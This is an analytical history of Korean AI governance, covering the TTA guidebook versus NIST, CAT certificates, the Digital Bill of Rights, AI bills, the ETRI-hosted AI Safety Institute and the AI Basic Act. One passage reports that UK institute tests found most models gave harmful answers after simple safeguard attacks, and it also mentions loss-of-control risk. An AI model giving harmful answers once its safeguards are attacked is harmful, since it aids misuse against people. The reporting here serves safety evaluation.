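NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. Its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) are divided into 72 subcategories. In December 2024 two TTA researchers, Yejin Shin and JoonHo Kwak, compared the framework with the guidebook item by item, in consultation with NIST. They found that 19 of the subcategories had no equivalent in the guidebook, while only four of the guidebook's 67 items had no equivalent in the framework.

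Those four are practical: plotting the distribution of the training data, collecting data with different devices, checking whether the team has removed too many features, and looking for bias in the user interface. NIST's framework is mostly higher-level, aimed at managers deciding what their organisation should do.

Of the 19 gaps in the guidebook, some hardly matter for safety, such as the business value of a system or the environmental cost of training it. Several others matter a good deal to anyone who wants to test whether a system is safe:

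- **Risk tolerance.** NIST expects an organisation to determine how much risk it will accept. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in two of every thousand conversations. Without a limit set in advance, the developer has a number but no way to say whether the chatbot has failed.
- **Test records.** NIST's subcategory covers the test sets, the metrics and the tools. Without these records, an outside examiner can't repeat the test or find out whether the model had already seen the questions in training.
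- **The decision to go ahead.** NIST wants someone to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The guidebook has a test plan for before the launch and a safe mode for afterwards, but no item on whether to launch at all.
- **Pre-trained models.** A firm that builds its service on another company's language model depends heavily on that model. NIST includes regular monitoring of it. The guidebook's requirement 7 covers open-source libraries, with checks on licences, compatibility, vulnerabilities and whether a library is still active. A model could pass all of them and still behave badly.

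NIST also has a subcategory for risks that are hard to assess with existing measurement techniques, and the guidebook has no equivalent. This is a serious gap for the most advanced models, because there may be no known way to test for the abilities that cause the most concern.

The count of 19 probably understates the difference, because some of the matches are weak. NIST's subcategory on safety calls for regular evaluation, a demonstration that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and proof that the system can fail safely. The only guidebook item matched to it is about obtaining a simulator if the system needs a virtual test environment. The two items matched to NIST's subcategory on privacy risk both concern protected attributes, which relate to discrimination rather than privacy. Explanation is well covered, with eleven guidebook items matched to a single NIST subcategory.

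TTA's guidebook was for people building particular products, and NIST's framework would give an engineer little help with a skewed dataset. Shin and Kwak intended their tables for people who use both documents. Still, the guidebook's gaps are mostly in areas that a body testing AI for safety would have to work out first.

### Certification

TTA's Center for Trustworthy AI has two teams. One does policy research, which by late 2024 included testing frameworks for generative AI and risk management for general-purpose models. The other runs the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), advises businesses and develops verification tools. In 2021, the ministries had planned to introduce a guidebook, then verification, then certification. CAT was the last of these steps, and the October 2023 plan scheduled voluntary certification to start that November.

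*KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'* (Yun, 2026) calls the certification a "private, self-regulatory" scheme. Asia Economy's *FortytwoMaru, First in Korea to Obtain AI Reliability Certification* describes it as run by MSIT and TTA. Both descriptions are partly right. Companies apply voluntarily and TTA does the examining, but MSIT has funded TTA's work on trustworthiness.

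Examiners assess how a company manages risk and governs its technology, and then assess a set of trust attributes. Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0* says there are six attributes but lists nine terms, including safety, security, transparency and robustness. TTA presumably groups some of them together. The number of requirements seems to depend on the product, since TTA assessed the start-up FortyTwoMaru's language model on 11 detailed requirements, while the guidebook has 15.

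Companies and other certificate holders have announced at least five certificates:

| Holder | What TTA certified | Date of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Muhayu | Monster, an AI job-interview service | under version 1.0 of CAT |
| FortyTwoMaru | LLM42, the first generative language model to pass | November 2024 |
| KT, a telecoms company | Mideum K 2.0 Base, a language model | before July 2026 |
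| Gyeonggi Province | its system of AI governance | May 2026 |
| KT | Mideum K 2.5 Pro, a language model with 32 billion parameters | July 2026, under version 2.0 |

The ministries had expected to start with smart speakers and chatbots, but three of these five are language models for business customers. A job-interview service falls in one of the areas the ministries had cited in 2021 when discussing high-risk AI. FortyTwoMaru had long known the criteria because its chief executive, Donghwan Kim, had been on the panel that discussed TTA's draft guidebook in November 2021.

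Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, received the first certificate for governance. DigitalToday reports that TTA used ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt AI, and reviewed decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management. Under the province's system, the governor has final responsibility, a committee advises, and an AI bureau coordinates. Because this kind of certificate covers the organisation, it is not evidence that any particular AI system in the province's offices works well.

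Product certificates also have limits. In *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs*, Shin, Kwak and colleagues (2023) compared four earlier schemes, from the engineering association IEEE, the World Economic Forum, the French testing laboratory LNE and the Korean Standards Association. The researchers found that examiners and clients mostly agreed between themselves what to test, so two similar-looking certificates could rest on quite different examinations. They wanted an international standard as a common basis. Their criticism holds even though four of the five worked at TTA, which was about to offer its own certificate.

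CAT is an improvement in that it is based on a common list. But judging by the guidebook, much of the examination checks whether the company has suitable procedures, so a certificate is better evidence that a system was developed carefully than that it behaves well in use. None of the 67 items covers whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, an omission that hardly mattered for the systems TTA had in mind in 2021 but matters more for a large language model.

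A certificate also applies to the version that TTA examined. KT's second certificate meant that two successive models had each passed once, though the headline of Yun's E-Daily article about it announced the first Korean model "to pass continuous verification". LNE, by comparison, repeats its audit every year for three years. The strong benchmark results in KT's announcement, including a task completion rate of about 87% on a test of AI agents, did not come from CAT.

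Buyers had other certificates to choose from. The Korean Standards Association had certified products of LG CNS and three other companies in July 2020, at a ceremony that Asia Economy's *Pyojun Association Holds World's First AI Certification Award Ceremony* called a world first. In June 2024 the trade ministry announced the "first domestic" AI certificate, which the Korea Testing Laboratory had issued to Hyundai AutoEver for a system that finds surface defects, according to Asia Economy's *Hyundai AutoEver Awarded Korea's First Industrial AI Certification*. FortyTwoMaru's certificate, also described as a "first", followed five months later. Shin and colleagues had predicted roughly this kind of confusion.

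### Under the AI Basic Act

In January 2026, when the AI Basic Act took effect, TTA announced that it wanted to become a leading institution for AI trustworthiness, according to DigitalToday (2026). The law increased the guidebook's influence. MSIT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a non-binding guideline for operators of "high-impact" AI (the law's term for what earlier texts called high-risk), is based mainly on the guidebook, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. The ministry chose the guidebook because it was practical and suited Korean conditions.

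The gain for certification is smaller. Under the guideline, larger operators should have either an independent internal unit or an outside body assess their systems. A CAT certificate would be one obvious way to meet the second option, but a company can choose the first and not get certified. In 2021 the ministries had also considered giving certified products priority in public purchasing. That priority came in July 2026 with a new procedure for confirming which AI products qualify. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) outlines the procedure.

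Tables in the guideline match the law's duties with the three source documents. Ten of TTA's 15 requirements appear in these tables, under headings such as risk management and human oversight, but none of the three requirements on bias do. MSIT went further than TTA on consent. It said that operators who train on personal data should have lawful consent or take measures such as pseudonymisation, and should set rules for how long they keep the data and how they destroy it.

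## The Digital Bill of Rights and the decision to found a safety institute, 2022 to 2024

While TTA was writing its guidebooks for developers, President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted a text that other countries might adopt. In September 2022, he called for a "new digital order" in a speech at New York University that the government has since called the New York Initiative. He promised a Digital Bill of Rights at Davos in January 2023, and spoke on the same theme at Harvard in April and the Sorbonne in June. On 21 September 2023, he returned to New York University and set out five principles in *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*. The cabinet received the finished charter on 25 September, and MSIT published it that day.

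The full title of the Digital Bill of Rights is the Charter on the Values and Principles of a Digital Shared Prosperity Society. The preamble's three paragraphs cover the changes that digital technology is bringing, the goal of a society that innovates and shares the benefits fairly, and Korea's proposal that the rest of the world join in. It treats the enjoyment of digital technology as a universal human right.

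MSIT's commentary on the charter, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2023), traces the phrase "shared prosperity" to a study that KISDI and a group of academic societies had been running since 2021. The researchers sorted possible futures by whether a country pursues innovation or safety and whether many people or only a few enjoy the gains. In a public survey, 62.3% preferred innovation with shared gains and 27.4% preferred safety with shared gains. Respondents could not choose both innovation and safety, although the charter has room for both, so the survey is weak evidence that people would trade one for the other.

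The Digital Bill of Rights has 28 articles in six chapters. The first chapter sets out the five principles, one per article, and each of the other chapters elaborates on one principle.

| Principle | Articles | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom and rights | 6–11 | access to services, free expression, control of personal data, rest from digital work |
| Fair access and equal opportunity | 12–16 | competition, digital assets, digital literacy, social safety nets |
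| Safety and trust | 17–21 | ethical development, digital risks, privacy, false information, children |
| Innovation | 22–25 | freedom to innovate, better regulation, public support |
| Human well-being | 26–28 | sustainability, the digital divide between countries, international norms |

Under Article 3, the general principle on safety, digital technology must be reliable enough not to threaten individuals or society, and there must be means and procedures for dealing with digital risks. The article doesn't name anyone who has to provide them. The more detailed articles, which Digital Watch's *South Korea's Digital Bill of Right* summarises in English, are these:

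- Article 17: people should develop and use digital technology responsibly and ethically
- Article 18: society should prevent and manage digital risks, with information that is open and easy to understand
- Article 19: individuals should have protection from unlawful identification and tracking
- Article 20: there should be measures against false information and harmful content, and help for victims of digital crime
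- Article 21: children and young people should have a safe digital environment

AI is only one of the technologies the charter covers. The ministry's examples for Article 18 are the safety of telecoms networks and self-driving cars. In 2021, the ministries postponed the right to refuse an AI service. The charter's closest provision to that right is Article 10, on asking for a non-digital alternative in public services.

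### A charter without a plan

The charter has no legal force. Vice Minister Park Yun-kyu hoped that lawmakers and companies would follow it much as courts follow the constitution, according to Lee Jae-lim's *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*. The comparison overstates the charter's force, since no one can use it to strike down a law, as a court can with the constitution. Asia Economy's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'* reports that, at the launch, Park named two laws that would build on the charter, an AI act and a digital inclusion act. Asked which body would coordinate the ministries' scattered work on digital questions, he said that there were no concrete discussions yet.

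The fullest criticism came from Jo Gye-won, a political researcher at Korea University, in *The New Social Contract and the Digital Bill of Rights* (2024). Jo argued that the government had never explained which gap in existing human rights law the charter was supposed to fill. Most of the rights in it were already under discussion within Korea's constitution and statutes, so restating them did little more than clarify the direction of policy. Jo made a similar complaint about the 2020 Ethics Standards, arguing that it was hard to tell how they affected AI development.

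Jo also thought that a year was too short and the process too top-down. The government had held 14 meetings and opened a website for comments. Canada held 30 discussions across the country in four months before it wrote its digital charter, and Spain had passed a law on digital rights three years before adopting its charter. The Korean ministry surveyed the problems that digital technology was causing only after the charter, too late to inform it.

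Some of this criticism is a little harsh. Unlike the 2019 consultations, the council that discussed the drafts included organisations of older people, disabled people and consumers. But the complaint about the missing plan is hard to answer. It came from Jo's article, which began as a chapter in a research report by KISDI, and KISDI had helped to prepare the charter.

MSIT held that the charter was a first step and that the responsible ministries would work out legal changes later, after public discussion and research. An AI law followed, but members of the National Assembly had been proposing AI laws for years, so the charter can't be given much credit for it.

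### The AI bills, 2021 to 2023

The first wave of bills, from 2017 to 2019, lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2020. Most were about promoting new industries. The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, had objected to one of them because it lacked human rights protections, as Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. The commission was worried about discrimination and surveillance.

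Members of the next Assembly introduced nine more bills between July 2020 and November 2021. Park and colleagues highlight two that show how much the sides disagreed after the Lee Luda affair.

The Act on Artificial Intelligence, proposed in July 2021, was mostly industrial policy. Nearly three-quarters of it concerned the development and use of AI. Developers only had to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy and faced no penalty if they did not. Park and colleagues doubted that these provisions would create any duty a court could apply.

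The Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence followed in November. It set specific duties for developers and operators, gave rights to users, and provided for a committee to deliberate on high-risk AI, meaning AI with a significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights. The bill had seven categories:

- AI related to human life
- biometric identification
- the running of infrastructure such as transport, water and electricity
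- hiring, evaluation and placement of staff
- essential services such as emergency response and credit rating
- powers of the state, such as criminal investigation, that could violate fundamental rights
- immigration, asylum and border control

The list closely resembles the European Commission's proposal from that April. A companion chatbot such as Luda probably falls outside all seven categories, so only the bill's general duties would have applied to ScatterLab.

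A third bill, in 2022, was an attempt at compromise. It kept the high-risk category but required operators only to notify users, much as the ministries had planned in 2021, and left it to the government to develop the means of making AI trustworthy. It also made "preferential permission and ex-post regulation" a basic rule for AI. The phrase came from a 2018 amendment to the general law on administrative regulation and restated the old policy of promoting first and regulating later.

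In 2023 a consolidated bill combined these and other proposals. Companies objected to its strict requirements for high-risk AI, and civic groups objected to its rule of permitting first. Both had some grounds for complaint, because the two provisions conflicted. The duties for high-risk systems are meant to apply before anyone gets hurt, while the permission rule is a reason to wait until someone has been. Companies could not rely on the rule to exempt them from the duties, and if officials interpreted the duties in light of the rule, patients and job applicants would be left without reliable protection.

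The Human Rights Commission took up this contradiction in July 2023. Park and colleagues cite its decision as an example of the criticism that lawmakers were trying to prevent the risks of AI while also tolerating them, by preferring to regulate afterwards or by leaving out necessary sanctions. The objection is strongest when later regulation can't repair the damage, as when a medical system fails or someone is wrongfully deported. Waiting makes more sense for a product whose faults are easy to correct.

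Two stricter bills were proposed in 2023. One gave operators many duties but limited the sanctions to civil penalties. The other banned some uses of AI and set criminal penalties for offenders, yet it too referred to permitting first and regulating later. The Assembly's term ended in May 2024 without an AI law.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

By then the government had taken up the idea of an AI safety institute, which appears in none of these bills as Park and colleagues describe them. On 1 and 2 November 2023, five weeks after the charter, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with ministers from 28 countries. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, presented plans for national AI safety institutes. Yoon spoke by video about the Digital Bill of Rights. In meetings, the Koreans told other delegations that they wanted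 minimal regulation to avoid holding back the industry, according to *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance at the first AI Safety Summit* (2023). The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised to think carefully about a framework for safety testing and about research institutes for AI safety.

These institutes tested for different things than TTA's certification did. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024), a report from the state-funded Software Policy and Research Institute, describes the British institute's work up to May 2024. To measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, its staff tested whether five unnamed large language models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological misuse, act without supervision, and resist attempts to get around their safeguards. Some models answered chemistry and biology questions as well as people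 with doctorates, and most gave harmful answers after simple attacks on their safeguards.

Korea did not yet have an AI safety institute when it hosted the next summit with Britain in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, supporting the creation of safety institutes and a network between them. In an annex, they proposed that such bodies share information about models, monitor incidents, and exchange tests and datasets. Fourteen Korean and foreign companies made a separate pledge that included taking account of feedback from AI safety institutes.

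Yoon announced on the first day that Korea would set up an AI safety institute. On the second day, Minister Lee told reporters that it would be at ETRI. *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) quotes Lee as saying, "We cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society."

### Why ETRI?

The government does not seem to have given an official reason for choosing ETRI over TTA or a new body. Lee gave none in his reported remarks in May. When MSIT presented the detailed plan on 18 October, it said officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes and then worked with advisory and preparatory committees, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. But none of those countries had put its institute in a laboratory like ETRI. Britain's was inside the science ministry, the American one was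 at NIST, the standards agency, and Japan's was at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which evaluates and certifies the security of IT products. TTA would have been the obvious host if Korea had followed the American or Japanese model.

Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reports the argument ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, made on 27 June that ETRI could pay enough to attract a leading figure from industry. He mentioned Ha Jung-woo, head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, as a candidate. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in technology royalties over three years, and on 26 June the government had allowed its research institutes to spend such royalties on salaries. The new rule can't fully explain the choice of ETRI, because Lee had named it a month before the rule changed.

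The better explanation may be that ETRI already employed researchers. TTA was good at checking products against a list, but no settled list existed for the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park, and someone had to do the research first. ETRI also had some experience of testing. It later announced that its researchers had spent over five years on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard that gives an overview of how to test AI systems. A separate public body would probably have taken longer to create, especially without an AI law to base it on. One drawback of choosing ETRI was that it earns money by licensing technology, which is awkward for the host of an institute that is supposed to evaluate other people's technology.

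### The institute at its opening

The October plan gave the institute three goals: to advance the scientific understanding of AI safety, improve safety policies and systems, and help Korean companies make their AI safe. It would have policy, evaluation and technology divisions, with offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Ten people from ETRI and staff on loan from other institutions would run it at first, and about 20 more people would join from 2025. The British institute had about 100 staff in January 2024, including about 30 technical experts.

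Kim Myuhng-joo became the institute's first director on 12 November. According to MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024), Kim was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University with expertise in "ethical and trustworthy" AI. Kim was also a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group set up to put the OECD's principles into practice. The institute therefore got a director from the field of the earlier policy rather than the industry executive Bang had mentioned.

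The institute opened on 27 November. In The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024), Kim described it as an organisation that would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that might hurt their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". The institute most clearly follows the earlier policy in relying on companies' cooperation. Kim had already talked with European officials about how Korean firms could gain exemptions when they entered the European market.

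Many of the participants were also familiar from earlier policy work. At the institute's opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to cooperate on policy, evaluation and research. They included Naver and Kakao, whose ethics principles the ministries had praised in 2021, and KT, which TTA later certified. Yeom Jae-ho, who had chaired the council on the Digital Bill of Rights, attended as vice chairman of the National AI Committee, a new presidential body, according to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The memorandum gave the institute partners but, like the earlier voluntary schemes, no power to demand access to a model, as far as the reports show.

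The methods are harder to compare because the plan named fields of work but no particular tests. Research to counter deepfakes had been on the government's agenda since 2019. The plan's aim of developing a safety framework with companies also resembles TTA's work on the guidebook, though TTA kept both the guidebook and CAT.

The institute was to cover a wider range of risks than before, adding misuse and loss of control (when people can no longer direct or stop a system) to technical faults. International testing was also new. A week before the opening, Kim was in San Francisco for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose agenda covered AI-generated content, risk assessment and the evaluation of foundation models (large models on which many products are built). Korea agreed to study with Japan and Singapore why a model may answer the same question differently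 in different languages and cultures, since testing only in English could miss faults that Korean users would regularly encounter.

### The AI Basic Act

The institute opened without an AI law to support it. Kim told reporters he hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act and that it would be compatible with the European law, according to Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 and gave companies a year to prepare.

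The act made room for much of the earlier policy, as one can see from the article headings in the official text, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers:

| Earlier idea | Article of the AI Basic Act |
|---|---|
| National ethics standards, 2020 | 27: ethics principles |
| Self-regulation by companies | 28: private ethics committees |
| Voluntary certification, 2021 strategy | 30: support for verification and certification |
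| Notice to users, 2021 strategy | 31: transparency |
| Special rules for high-risk AI, 2021 strategy and bills | 33 and 34: confirmation of "high-impact" AI and duties of its operators |
| Social impact assessment, 2021 strategy | 35: impact assessment of high-impact AI |

Certification and the ethics principles stayed voluntary, but a statute with administrative fines now covered transparency and high-impact AI. Article 32 added a duty to ensure the safety of AI systems above a threshold of computing power. Such thresholds belong to the debate about advanced models and had no counterpart in the Ethics Standards or the guidebook.

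The old preference for growth also survived. In the January 2026 version, the chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles and the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), Yang Seung-yeop sees the law as a mixture of the European model, which stresses fundamental rights, and the American one, which stresses industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), Kim Sejin and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, praised the industrial part and criticised the rest, arguing that the computing threshold, the labels and the reporting on high-impact AI would create paperwork without making companies much more accountable. Their criticism has some force against the threshold, since the computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but less against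 the labels, which at least tell people that they are dealing with AI.

The dispute of 2023 continued after the vote. When members of the Assembly proposed suspending some of the duties on companies, the Human Rights Commission urged caution, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The amendment that passed on 30 December 2025 kept the act's articles on transparency, safety and high-impact AI. The amended law also requires policymakers to hear from people who have difficulty using AI. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry's draft decree of May 2026 included job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in this group. On 20 July 2026 the Assembly received another bill, which would add human rights and anti-discrimination standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish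 human rights protections*.

Article 12 is devoted to the institute. MSIT's announcement of the 2024 vote listed the institute and the National AI Committee as parts of the system for carrying out AI policy. Article 12 is in the chapter on that system, along with the articles on the committee and an AI policy centre, while the companies' duties are in a separate chapter. This fits Kim's account of the institute as a source of research and support that leaves regulation to others.
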